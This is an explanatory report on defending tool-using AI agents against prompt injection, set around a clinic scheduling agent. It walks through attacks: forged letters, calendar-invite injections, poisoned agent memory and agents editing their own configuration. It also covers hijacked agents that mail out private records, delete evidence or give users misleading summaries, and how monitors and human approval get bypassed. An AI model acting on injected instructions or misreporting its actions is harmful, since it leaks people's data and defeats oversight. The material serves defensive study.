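One of Dongol's examples is an assistant that sends its owner's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an attacker's email that isn't a meeting request gets the assistant to send the calendar, the assistant has exceeded its instructions but leaked nothing new, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. If the assistant also holds a reset code and an injection makes it send that, that is a new leak, because no genuine request would have produced the code.

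Dongol defines the attacker by what it can observe, how it controls the model's disobedience, and what an obeyed instruction can do. His main theorem is that if the monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, no plan leaks anything extra to an attacker who sees the agent's messages but not their timing. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. Dongol checked the proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program.

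This protection would seriously limit the clinic's agent, which could no longer send mail after reading a patient's message. It also covers only leaks, and only for agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. An attacker could get every appointment on Tuesday cancelled without learning anything, and the theorem doesn't cover that attack.

### Assuming that the model is already misled

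A security engineer can also ignore why the model went wrong. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, by the independent researcher David Mellafe Zuvic, assumes that the model has proposed a harmful tool call and examines whether the surrounding software would execute it. The software receives the same call whether the cause is a hostile email or a backdoor planted in the model's weights.

Relying on the model to stop itself is risky. *AgentVisor* reports that models can often recognise an injection when asked to look for one, yet still act on it while using tools. In 25 of the 509 executions logged in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), the model stated in the same response that the claim behind the action was forged. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did stop after detecting a forgery, so the behaviour depends on the model.

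Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of three sets of tools for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. He distinguished capability gating, which controls which tools an agent has, from per-call authorisation, which controls whether it may make a particular call with specific values. Developers tend to confuse the two. All three sets of tools had capability gating by default, and none had per-call authorisation that refuses a call unless a policy permits it.

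In LangChain and LlamaIndex, the software looks up the tool the model named and runs it with the values the model supplied. It may check that the values are in the right format, but a correctly formatted account number can still belong to an attacker. Developers can add a human approval step, though neither framework requires one. Stripe's toolkit lets developers limit which actions are permitted and what the access key can reach. Within those limits, it passes on the amount, customer and other details the model chose.

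Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the risk by giving LangChain a fixed model output that changed a payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's default code executed the change against a mock payment system. He then added his own checker, ScopeGate, which compares each call with limits the operator wrote in advance, such as a list of verified accounts, before the call can run. ScopeGate refused the call. It also stopped all 48 of his prepared bypass attempts and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that saw its refusals and adapted over 40 rounds. An earlier version wrongly allowed a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number". The study documents unsafe defaults in public code, but it doesn't establish how many deployed agents have the flaw, because it tested no live service and didn't inspect Stripe's remote servers.

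The quality of the checks makes a large difference. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tested four checkers on 33 working variants of harmful calls. A simple list of permitted tools let through 27, naive checks on the values 18, more careful value checks 6, and a checker that tied permissions to the user's task 1. They then ran 156 attack episodes on each of two small open models. With the task-based checker in place, the models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, but harmful actions got through in only 1.3% and 7.7%. The attacks didn't adapt to the defence.

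### CaMeL and ToolFence

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads untrusted content, but it has no tools and can only return values, such as a date from an email. The program stores these values without showing them to the planning model. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, each value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, ordinary software checks these records against the operator's policies.

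A hostile email can therefore change a value or determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step to the program. For Ana's message, the planning model would write a program that extracts the day she wants, looks for a free slot, moves the appointment and replies. If the email also asked for another patient's record, the program would have no step for fetching it. Stopping an attacker from changing a value, such as the reply address, also requires a suitable policy.

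The drawback is that the planning model has to write its program without access to the content. Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL originally solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel jobs, against 84% without a defence. Other studies found larger drawbacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o the median task used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that delegate industrial tasks to other agents. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so stronger models seem to be better at planning without the content.

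ToolFence keeps the agent's usual loop and checks its tool calls. Before the agent reads anything, an isolated language model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, how many times the agent may use it, and the permitted source of every sensitive value. If a user asks the agent to pay 100 dollars to a named company, the permission covers one payment of that amount to that company. Ordinary software then compares each proposed call with the list. When a call needs a permission that isn't on the list, another isolated model decides whether the user's request justifies adding it.

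Li and colleagues compared the two designs on AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max. They measured time on a subset of 200 cases.

| Defence | Attack cases that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Time relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 66.3% | 1 |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 43.1% | 12.95 |
| ToolFence | 0.0% | 64.3% | 1.63 |

ToolFence appears to have much lower overhead here, although its own designers made the comparison. Its guarantee is also weaker. The software enforces permissions exactly, but language models write those permissions and can add more, so it also enforces their mistakes. On AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads an attack across several records the agent finds as it works, 29.4% of attacks succeeded against ToolFence, compared with 76.3% with no defence. Some succeeded by making a harmful step look like a necessary part of the job, which led the reviewing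 model to approve permissions that were too broad.

When Li's team removed the checks on individual values in a test with another model, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. The calls used tools the task needed, so checking the tool's name wasn't enough. The emergency slot in Ana's case also needs a check on individual values.

CaMeL has a different gap when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent searched a database, another sent notifications and a third coordinated them, with CaMeL protecting each one. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the data to the attacker. The attack succeeded even though CaMeL's guarantee held for each agent individually. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases on average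 with CaMeL on each agent, compared with 12.9% without it. A revised protocol that sends outside data through a separate channel reduced the success rate to zero.

### Enforce from outside or train the model

Some researchers, including Narisetty's group, want enforcement to come from outside the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends using the model as a first filter and a separate check to make the final decision. Checks don't always reduce the number of tasks completed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a case in which they raised the completion rate by blocking actions that would have ruined the task beyond recovery.

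The other approach is to train models to resist attacks. The method in *SecOPD* (2026) trains a model on inputs that contain an attack so that it behaves as it would on the clean versions. *SecPO* (2026) reports that training on simulated attacks protected a model against stronger ones it hadn't seen, and concludes that "a model alone can be very robust". It fairly objects to claims of guaranteed security on the grounds that attackers have also broken sandboxes that people believed were secure.

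Commercial models have become much harder to hijack. In the indirect injection benchmark reported in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with probability 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded across 129 browser test scenarios. But attackers succeeded against the best GPT-5.6 variant with probability 20.0% within 15 attempts on the same benchmark. If a clinic's supplier switched from Opus 5 to that model, attacks could become ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts, even if nothing else changed. Training on more attacks doesn't reliably help. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* that it left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may consist of one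 attack repeated.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to, since *SecPO* also recommends several layers of defence. The clinic's choice depends on whether it can write down an exact rule. "Send a record only to the address on file for that patient" is easy to state and to enforce outside the model, and a breach is permanent, so even a 2% failure rate is hard to justify. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for whether a polite email to a patient is misleading, so in that case the clinic has to rely on the model's training and on whoever reads the email.

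### Harm that a guarantee permits

A checker enforces its policy even if the policy is wrong. *AGENTCAP* (2026) offers a deterministic guarantee only if the policy's author has correctly identified the permitted actions and the trustworthy sources. If the clinic's policy lets the agent send records to any address in the patient's file, it also lets the agent send them to an address in a forged letter that staff filed last year. The checker would approve the email and record it as compliant.

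Some attacks need no forbidden tool call. ScopeGate doesn't control what an agent tells its user, so a hijacked agent could still falsely tell a receptionist that a patient has no allergies. A permitted call can also contain false information. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an attacker with full control of the model, with their strictest checker in place. The attacker achieved something unauthorised in 23.1% of episodes, for example by putting a false statement in a permitted report or a harmful link in a permitted email. They rated the average harm at 0.69 out of 10, but their scale rates the tool and ignores the content, so a false allergy record would get a low score.

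False information can also steer a choice that the user authorised. *Agenra* (2026) gives the example of a compromised directory that returns the wrong address. The user asked the agent to look the address up there, so the checker correctly allows the agent to use the answer. CaMeL has the same limitation when a program branches on the content of a message. If the clinic's program offers a patient an urgent appointment whenever a message describes certain symptoms, anyone can get one by describing them, and the agent will still have followed its instructions.

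Human approval helps only if it covers the specific action taken and the person reads what they are approving. In one of Dongol's examples, the owner approves a reply and the monitor then permits the next email, whatever it contains, so an injected call uses that permission to send private data. Tying approval to the exact recipient and text prevents this, but the decision still depends on the reader's attention. A reviewer who catches 90% of bad requests, independently each time, has about a 93% chance of missing at least one in 25. Aljumaily and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulation and suggest refusing automatically after a set number of requests.

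An attacker may also deceive the user. In a test of ToolFence's permissions, the software wrongly accepted 5 of 285 unauthorised calls, all from one banking task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. ToolFence found the number in the authenticated request, as required, and allowed the payment. Li and colleagues consider this a basic limit of checking where values come from. At the clinic, a caller could pose as Ana and ask the receptionist to send Ana's records to a new address. If the receptionist believed the caller and typed that address into a request, the agent would send the records there.

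## Modelling attacks in several stages

When a caller poses as Ana, the first step of the attack happens on the phone, where checks on tool calls don't apply. To model the whole attack, the clinic has to write down each step, what it depends on, and who could notice it.

### The original kill chain

The US military uses the term "kill chain" for the steps of finding and attacking a target. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) applied the idea to computer intrusions at the defence company Lockheed Martin. An intruder researches a target (reconnaissance), hides malicious software in a file such as a PDF (weaponization), sends it (delivery) and gets it to run (exploitation). The software then installs itself so that it can stay on the system (installation) and connects to a server the intruder controls (command and control). Only then can the intruder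 steal or damage what they were after (actions on objectives).

The intruder needs every phase to work, so in this model "just one mitigation breaks the chain". The model also gives defenders a reason to study failed attacks. In an example from the paper, defenders block an intrusion in December and find a previously unknown exploit in it. In March the same intruder changes the packaging and delivery but reuses the exploit, so the defenders still have a countermeasure that works.

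### Five stages, then seven

In January 2026, Nassi, Schneier and Brodt adapted the kill chain to language models, with five stages: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence, lateral movement and actions on objective. In February, Nassi and colleagues, now including Elad Feldman, added two more stages, reconnaissance and command-and-control. They call the hostile text that drives such an attack "promptware" because they think it behaves like malware. Here are the seven stages applied to the clinic.

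| Stage | What it means for the agent | What it presupposes | Where the clinic could see or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | A stranger's text enters its input | It reads something the stranger can write to | Filters on incoming text; a separate model without tools to read it |
| Privilege escalation | It does something its training or instructions told it to refuse | Hostile text in the input, and a refusal to overcome | Training the model; marking untrusted text |
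| Reconnaissance (added in February) | It looks up which records and tools it can reach, on the attacker's behalf | Some access to that information | Logs of unusual searches |
| Persistence | Hostile text survives in a filed letter or the agent's notes | A store that the agent reads again later | Approval before anyone saves text; clearing the store |
| Command and control (added in February) | It keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | Persistence, and access to outside pages | Blocking or logging those requests |
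| Lateral movement | It passes the attack to another agent or program | A shared channel or broad permissions | Narrower permissions; comparing outgoing text with incoming text |
| Actions on objective | It leaks a record or cancels appointments | Permission to do so | Checks on each tool call; human approval |

In Lockheed Martin's model, the intruder does reconnaissance before sending anything, whereas promptware does it from inside, by getting the agent to describe its own surroundings. The promptware model has no stage for earlier reconnaissance, such as reading the clinic's website to learn the receptionist's name.

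In one case from the paper, researchers put hostile text in a calendar invitation to a user of Google Assistant. The text entered the model's input when the user asked about upcoming meetings, and it stayed in the calendar, where later questions could bring it up again. The text got the assistant to open Zoom, a different program, and stream video of the user. Nassi and colleagues count five stages in this attack, which did not include reconnaissance or command and control.

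They also sorted published defences by stage and found none aimed at reconnaissance, three each for command and control and for lateral movement, and seven for actions on objective. Every defence they classed as outright prevention made the system noticeably less useful.

### Persistence in an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions. When a session ends, software saves facts or preferences, and it adds the relevant ones to the agent's input in later sessions. If a hostile email gets the agent to save a false note, that note can continue the attack in later sessions without the email.

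Nassi and colleagues distinguish persistence that depends on retrieval from persistence that doesn't. The hostile letter in a patient's record is the first kind, because it does nothing until a later task makes the agent open that record. Memory that the software loads every time is the second kind. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an extreme case of this, in which a message gets an agent to edit its own configuration file, which the software loads at the start of every session and the model treats as authoritative.

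Text in such memory is guaranteed to reach the model, but the model may still ignore it, so the February paper is only partly right to describe reactivation as guaranteed. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured writing, retrieval and use separately. They gave six models documents containing hostile text and checked whether each model saved a false memory about its user. For memories meant to change later actions, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 91.5% of 200 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%.

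The researchers then placed false memories among harmless ones and started new sessions. When the new task was related to a false memory, the software retrieved that memory 94% to 98% of the time. When it did, the agents acted on the memory in 60% to 89% of sessions. For unrelated tasks, the retrieval rate fell to between 13% and 18%, and the rate of use fell to between 6% and 17%. Across all the steps, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. So a false note about Ana would mostly do harm when somebody next handles Ana's appointments. That may be months after anyone would think to look for the email.

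The agent can also make new copies of the note. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems on 155 series of tasks, placing hostile text in a single tool result. All five systems were susceptible. The paper separates cases where the original text survived from cases where the agent acted on it and saved a record of what it had done, which created a new copy. If the clinic's agent creates such a copy, deleting the original note won't be enough.

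They also report two success rates, one per run and one per task after the attack. Suppose an agent does 20 tasks after the attack and goes wrong in one. The run counts as a full success for the attacker, but the rate per task is only 5%. The clinic needs the rate per run because even a single leaked record can't be undone, and the rate per task to estimate how much checking the staff will have to do.

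The obvious defence is to stop the agent from saving notes while it handles an outsider's text. *MemPoison* (2026) offers some support for this, because it found that text from tools and other agents corrupted memory more often than text from the user. Telling the model to be careful is less dependable. One carefully tuned set of instructions cut the share of false memories that Kimi-K2.6 saved from 95.0% to 6.2%, but when Pulipaka and colleagues let the attack adapt to those instructions, the share rose to 64.6%. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero with the same defence.

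### What the 36 cases show

To show that their model describes real attacks, Nassi and colleagues classified 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Their abstract reports that at least 21 pass through four or more stages, and their table lists 22, 13 with four stages and nine with five. The stages added in February are rare even in this list, with reconnaissance occurring in one case and command and control in two.

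The paper calls the cases "prominent" and "popular" but gives no rule for choosing them. Many are demonstrations by security researchers, who have good reason to publish an attack that does something new. The list therefore shows that people can build attacks with four or five stages, often against commercial products, but not what share of attacks have that many stages or how often criminals attempt them.

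The share of cases with at least four stages rises from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025–2026, but this is weak evidence of a trend. Most of the rise occurs between 2023, which has only three cases, and 2024, and the later increase from 58% to 71% could easily be chance. Attacks have probably become longer anyway, since agents now have more tools and memory to abuse.

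The count also depends on what qualifies as a stage. Kodem's *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), a security company's review of the January version, asks whether two analysts would classify the same incident the same way. The February version doesn't answer this, and they could easily differ. An email that stays in a mailbox counts as persistence, even if the attack does all its damage the first time the agent reads it. Excluding persistence that consists only of text sitting in a store such as a mailbox reduces the count from 22 cases to 17.

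Privilege escalation makes a bigger difference. In ten cases, the table lists the escalation as "instruction override", meaning that the attacker's text overrode what the application or user had asked for. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) would class that as prompt injection, which is already the previous stage. In three more cases, including the EchoLeak attack, the entry records only that the product retrieved text or called a tool automatically. Without an escalation stage in those 13 cases, the number with four or more stages falls from 22 to 14. Fourteen cases are still enough to show that long attacks exist, but 21 of 36 is not a reliable measurement.

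### Stages an attacker can skip

Kodem objects mainly to treating jailbreaking as privilege escalation. The clinic's agent can already open any record and send mail, so a message can get it to do both without changing any permissions or overcoming a refusal.

McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, splits the stage into "alignment bypass", which defeats a refusal, and "capability abuse", which gets an agent to use permissions it already holds. An attack may involve either, both or neither, and McHugh classes EchoLeak as mainly capability abuse. The configuration change in *AgentWorm* also wasn't a conventional jailbreak, since the agent reasoned that the update was legitimate.

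Nassi and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that injection alone can be enough when the request looks ordinary, and that attackers may skip, merge or overlap stages. They offer the chain as an aid to thinking. That's a reasonable defence, but it undermines the most attractive part of the original, which was that blocking any one phase stops the attack. Blocking an optional stage stops only the attacks that use it. For example, even if the clinic cleared its agent's memory every night, a stranger could still obtain a record with one message.

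Only initial access and actions on objective appear in all 36 cases. Nobody can reliably prevent initial access with current models, so the final action is the only remaining stage where a control could stop every attack on the list. Kodem reaches the same conclusion by asking what the system allowed the agent to do. Nassi and colleagues also advise defenders to assume initial access and limit what follows. The middle stages are still worth defending because they determine how long an attack lasts and how far it spreads.

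The number of stages is a poor guide to severity, too. The clinic's worst path, in which a stranger's message leads the agent to mail out another patient's record, may need only two stages. Dehghantanha draws five separate reference paths instead of forcing attacks into one sequence. One path runs from retrieved content through the model to a tool, and another runs from agent to agent. The clinic can keep its attack tree and use the seven stages as a checklist for missing branches.

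### Where people come in

Neither kill chain has a stage for deceiving a person, though both allow for it. Hutchins and colleagues mention that an intruder can exploit users instead of software, and list a "vigilant user" as a way to detect delivery. In an attack on an agent, a person can be deceived before the attacker reaches the agent, or after the agent proposes an action but before it is carried out.

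The call from the false Ana comes before the agent is involved. The caller must be able to reach someone whose requests the agent obeys, and the call may leave no hostile text for a filter to find. The clinic has to catch the attack on the phone, for example by calling Ana back on the number already in her record. Persuading staff to file a forged letter also comes before the agent is involved, but it leaves hostile text that a later check might find.

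If an agent needs approval before it acts, an attacker has to get the agent to propose something harmful and the reviewer to accept it. According to McHugh, one function of an injection's "carrier", the harmless-looking document around it, is to get past human readers. The next section covers how often people are deceived this way.

The order of steps also matters. In one of the 36 cases, the writing assistant Notion AI saved its edits before the user approved them, so data could leave while the approval request was still on the screen. A modeller should check that nothing irreversible happens before the user answers.

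People can also complete an attack after the agent has acted. McHugh describes a case in which a hijacked assistant in Slack showed a user a link that sent data out when clicked. Blocking the agent's own internet access wouldn't have stopped the leak.

### Multiplying the stages

Some invented figures show what a staged model can calculate. Suppose an attacker sends a forged letter to a clinic, and the attack has three steps:

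- staff file the letter, with probability 0.1;
- if they file it, the agent reads it and proposes mailing out a record, with probability 0.5;
- if the agent proposes this, the receptionist approves, with probability 0.2.

The chance that the whole attack works at one clinic is

$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.01.$$

If the attacker tries 200 clinics and the results are independent, the chance that he succeeds at least once is

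$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

If the clinics halve the probability of any one step, perhaps by training receptionists so that they approve 10% of bad requests instead of 20%, the chance per clinic drops to 0.005 and the chance of at least one success to about 63%. Halving all three probabilities brings the chance of at least one success down to about 22%. To get it below 5%, the chance per clinic would have to fall to about 1 in 3,900.

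The 87% is the chance that the letter works on at least one of 200 clinics, which is the figure that matters to the attacker or to a supplier with all 200 as customers. Each clinic still faces a 1% risk from this letter, so a defence can look adequate to every customer but inadequate to the supplier.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step is valid only if each one is measured on cases that got through the earlier steps. Measuring each step separately, as people are often tempted to do, can underestimate the risk. A clinic might test its receptionist with random bad requests and find that she approves 20%. But if she also files the post, the letters that reach the approval step are the ones she has already found convincing. She might approve 60% of those, which would make the risk three times the estimate.

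The memory experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues show the same problem with real data. Half the later tasks were related to the false memory and half weren't. For GPT-5.5, the software retrieved the memory in 96% of related tasks and 13% of unrelated ones. When the memory was retrieved, the model acted on it in 79% of related tasks and 13% of unrelated ones. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of task and then averaging the results gives an overall rate of about 39%. Averaging each stage first gives 54.5% for retrieval and 46% for use, which multiply to about 25%. This is too low because the software retrieves the memory mostly in related tasks, where the model is also more likely to act on it.

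Targets aren't independent either, because many clinics may buy the same agent from the same supplier. In the invented figures, the 0.5 could mean that the letter has an even chance of working on the supplier's model everywhere or nowhere. The attacker's chance of at least one success would then fall from 87% to about 49%, but if the letter did work, he could expect four successes instead of two. The average number of stolen records would be unchanged, but the thefts would be concentrated in the cases where the letter works.

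Shared systems can help defenders in the same way. If one clinic reports the letter, the supplier can protect the other 199, which is why Hutchins and colleagues called an attacker's repetition a liability. It's less of a liability when the attack is written in ordinary language, because rewording a letter is much easier than finding a new software exploit. McHugh therefore recommends recording what an injection is meant to make the agent do, as well as its wording. Blocking one letter's text won't stop a reworded version, but a rule against mailing records to unverified addresses applies to both.

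## Studies of the people in a staged attack

The receptionist's 20% chance of approving a bad request was invented. Several studies measure how people respond in situations like this, and the clinic can use them to replace some of its guesses. A person can help an attacker in three roles, and in a small clinic one receptionist could fill all of them. A receiver believes the first deceptive message, like the receptionist who takes the call from the false Ana. A carrier unknowingly passes hostile text to the agent, perhaps by filing a forged letter. An approver accepts the harmful action that the agent then proposes.

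### Receivers

Most of the evidence on receivers comes from simulated phishing, in which an employer sends its staff fake malicious emails and records who clicks the link. The trial most relevant to the clinic took place at UC San Diego Health, a large US medical centre, which sent 19,789 employees one such email in each of eight months in 2023. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). The hospital had randomly assigned staff to five groups. Employees who clicked saw training material if they were in one of four groups, and only an error page if they were in the control group.

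The content of the email affected click rates far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Click rates in the trained groups were on average 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, which may partly explain the small difference. Staff who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may already have been more careful.

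In the first month, 9.7% of staff clicked. After eight months, 56% had clicked at least once, so an attacker who keeps sending emails can get clicks from many more people than a single email would. About 26% had clicked at least twice, and one person had clicked every time.

Researchers have also compared emails written by AI with emails written by people. In an early laboratory study with 112 participants, up to 44% clicked on messages from GPT-4 and up to 79% on messages that people wrote using psychological techniques. A 2024 trial with 101 participants found no such gap. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% clicked on personalised emails from human experts, 54% on fully automated ones and 12% on a control email. But with only about 25 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate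 difference between the experts and the AI.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 staff email addresses at a German university. Software searched the web for each address, and locally run AI models used the results to write a profile and an email. For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

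| Type of email | Number delivered | Share clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, written by a person | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |

The paper gives 10.0% for the first row because it divides by emails sent there and by emails delivered in the other rows.

Czybik and her or his co-authors conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but the comparison is uneven.

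The software could personalise emails only for people it found information about online, while most of the generic emails went to people it found nothing about. About 600 people with public information got a generic email, and roughly 6% of them clicked. The click rate for personalised emails was higher, but less than double that.

The trial probably understates what an attacker could do, since the models were modest and the university had warned staff to expect a phishing exercise. Each email cost about three cents, which is low enough to make personalized messages worthwhile even against a small clinic.

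Deception can also build up over many messages. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people chatted for seven days with a human and an AI that followed the same romance-scam playbook, and they came to trust the AI more. The sample is small, but the clinic shouldn't assume that a long, friendly correspondence comes from a person.

A click in these trials doesn't show that the person would have entered a password, or that they wouldn't have reported the email afterwards. The hospital and the university both let the test emails through their spam filters, which a real attacker would have to get past. Surveys are even weaker evidence of how people behave. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that people rated AI-written emails as less suspicious than real phishing samples, but those ratings don't show how many people would have clicked. None of these studies measured how often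 a receptionist believes a caller and types the caller's request into an agent.

### Carriers

No equivalent trial seems to have measured how often staff act as carriers by opening, filing or forwarding a document that contains text aimed at an agent. The closest evidence is from the San Diego trial, in which between 9.0% and 9.6% of recipients clicked on each of three fake shared documents.

That figure is probably too low for the clinic. Phishing training teaches people to distrust unexpected links, but a forged laboratory letter may contain no link and only need filing, which is part of the receptionist's job. She may also be unable to see the text meant for the agent. If the attacker has taken over the laboratory's real account, the sender's address will be correct too. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the university trial, advises organisations to assume that personalised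 phishing will eventually compromise some accounts.

The clinic should therefore assume that staff will nearly always file a letter that looks routine. The 10% in the invented example would make sense only if staff checked letters with the sender before filing them.

### Approvers

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts concern safe commands, so the approval rate doesn't measure how often users make mistakes. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they seem to read some requests more carefully than others.

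To measure how often people miss a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated filter blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval prompts with the filter. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they weren't protecting their own work.

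The figures also show that a human reviewer would add little to the filter. The filter missed 116 commands, and the testers rejected 6 of those, or about 5%. If the testers and the filter had made mistakes independently, the testers would have rejected about 16.

People did better when the requests were in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven.

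Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome, while 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The study also had no attacker trying to make the bad requests look reasonable.

In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants each worked through three tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one task the agent helped prepare a medical report from a questionnaire that someone had tampered with, and in another it leaked private information by email and deleted the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual. With only a disclaimer at the start, participants noticed 8.6% of attacks and correctly identified 2.7%. In the medical task, which they rated the most serious, they noticed 7.3%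 of attacks.

The paper describes the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it also counts 85 of the 303 as having noticed an attack, so the figure is probably a share of tasks. Every task contained an attack, so the study can't measure how often people would raise a false alarm. Participants were questioned after the work was done, so those who noticed an attack didn't necessarily stop it.

Checking harder doesn't always help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected its output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though they found defects much more often on some tasks than on others. An approval screen is also only as reliable as the information it shows, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) illustrates that a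 hijacked agent can give its user a harmless-sounding summary of what it has done.

### Habituation and fewer requests

Habituation means that people pay less attention to a prompt once they have seen it many times, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue". In the experiment with paid testers, people rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation is the obvious explanation for the drop, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

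Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Others turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, often because it showed a command without its effect on the files.

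A common proposal is to ask reviewers only about actions that matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that a system that asks about every action can be less safe than one that asks about fewer. The drop from 17% to 5% fits this argument, but Yan's experiment shows that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough.

In one of Yan's groups, an AI model approved the routine actions and referred only 10 of the 18 to participants, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved 46% of the bad ones, slightly more than the group that saw all 18. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 prompts on average and approved 67% of the bad actions they were asked about. Most of their rules required the agent to ask them, so they still had to decide later.

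Yan's simulated day may have been too short for habituation to matter much, since even the group that saw every prompt saw only 18. Showing people fewer requests could therefore still help over a working week. The study suggests that people need both more time to look at a request and a reason to look at it differently.

Li, Dai and colleagues found that interrupting participants with an alert they had to respond to raised the share who noticed the attack from 8.6% to 25%. The increase was largest where the output was easy to check. The share rose from 6% to 40% for a cover letter and from 10% to 50% for a web search, but only from 9% to 15% for email. The alerts also made some participants who missed the attack trust the agent more, because they took the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them.

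This suggests that the clinic's approval request should make the one important fact easy to check. The screen could show the recipient's address beside the one in the patient's record and flag that they differ, instead of asking the receptionist to approve a whole email. Nobody has tested that screen in a clinic, but it would require much less searching than the email task did.

### Choosing figures for the human steps

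No public study appears to have measured the whole chain from a deceived person to a harmful action by an agent. *Are You Sure?* comes closest, but it starts with an already compromised agent and ends with questions about what people noticed. The clinic has to combine results from different people doing different tasks, so it should use ranges.

| Human step | Closest measurement | Range to try |
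|---|---|---|
| Someone acts on a deceptive email | Clicks on one simulated phishing email | 2% to 31%, or higher for a well-written personal message |
| Someone passes a hostile document to the agent | None; clicks on fake shared documents are the nearest | 10% to almost 100% |
| Someone approves a harmful action | Approvals of excessive actions and dangerous commands | 40% to 95% |

The top of the approval range comes from testers who had already seen at least 50 prompts. If the other two figures stayed the same, replacing the invented 20% with this range would raise the forged letter's risk from 1% per clinic to between 2% and almost 5%.

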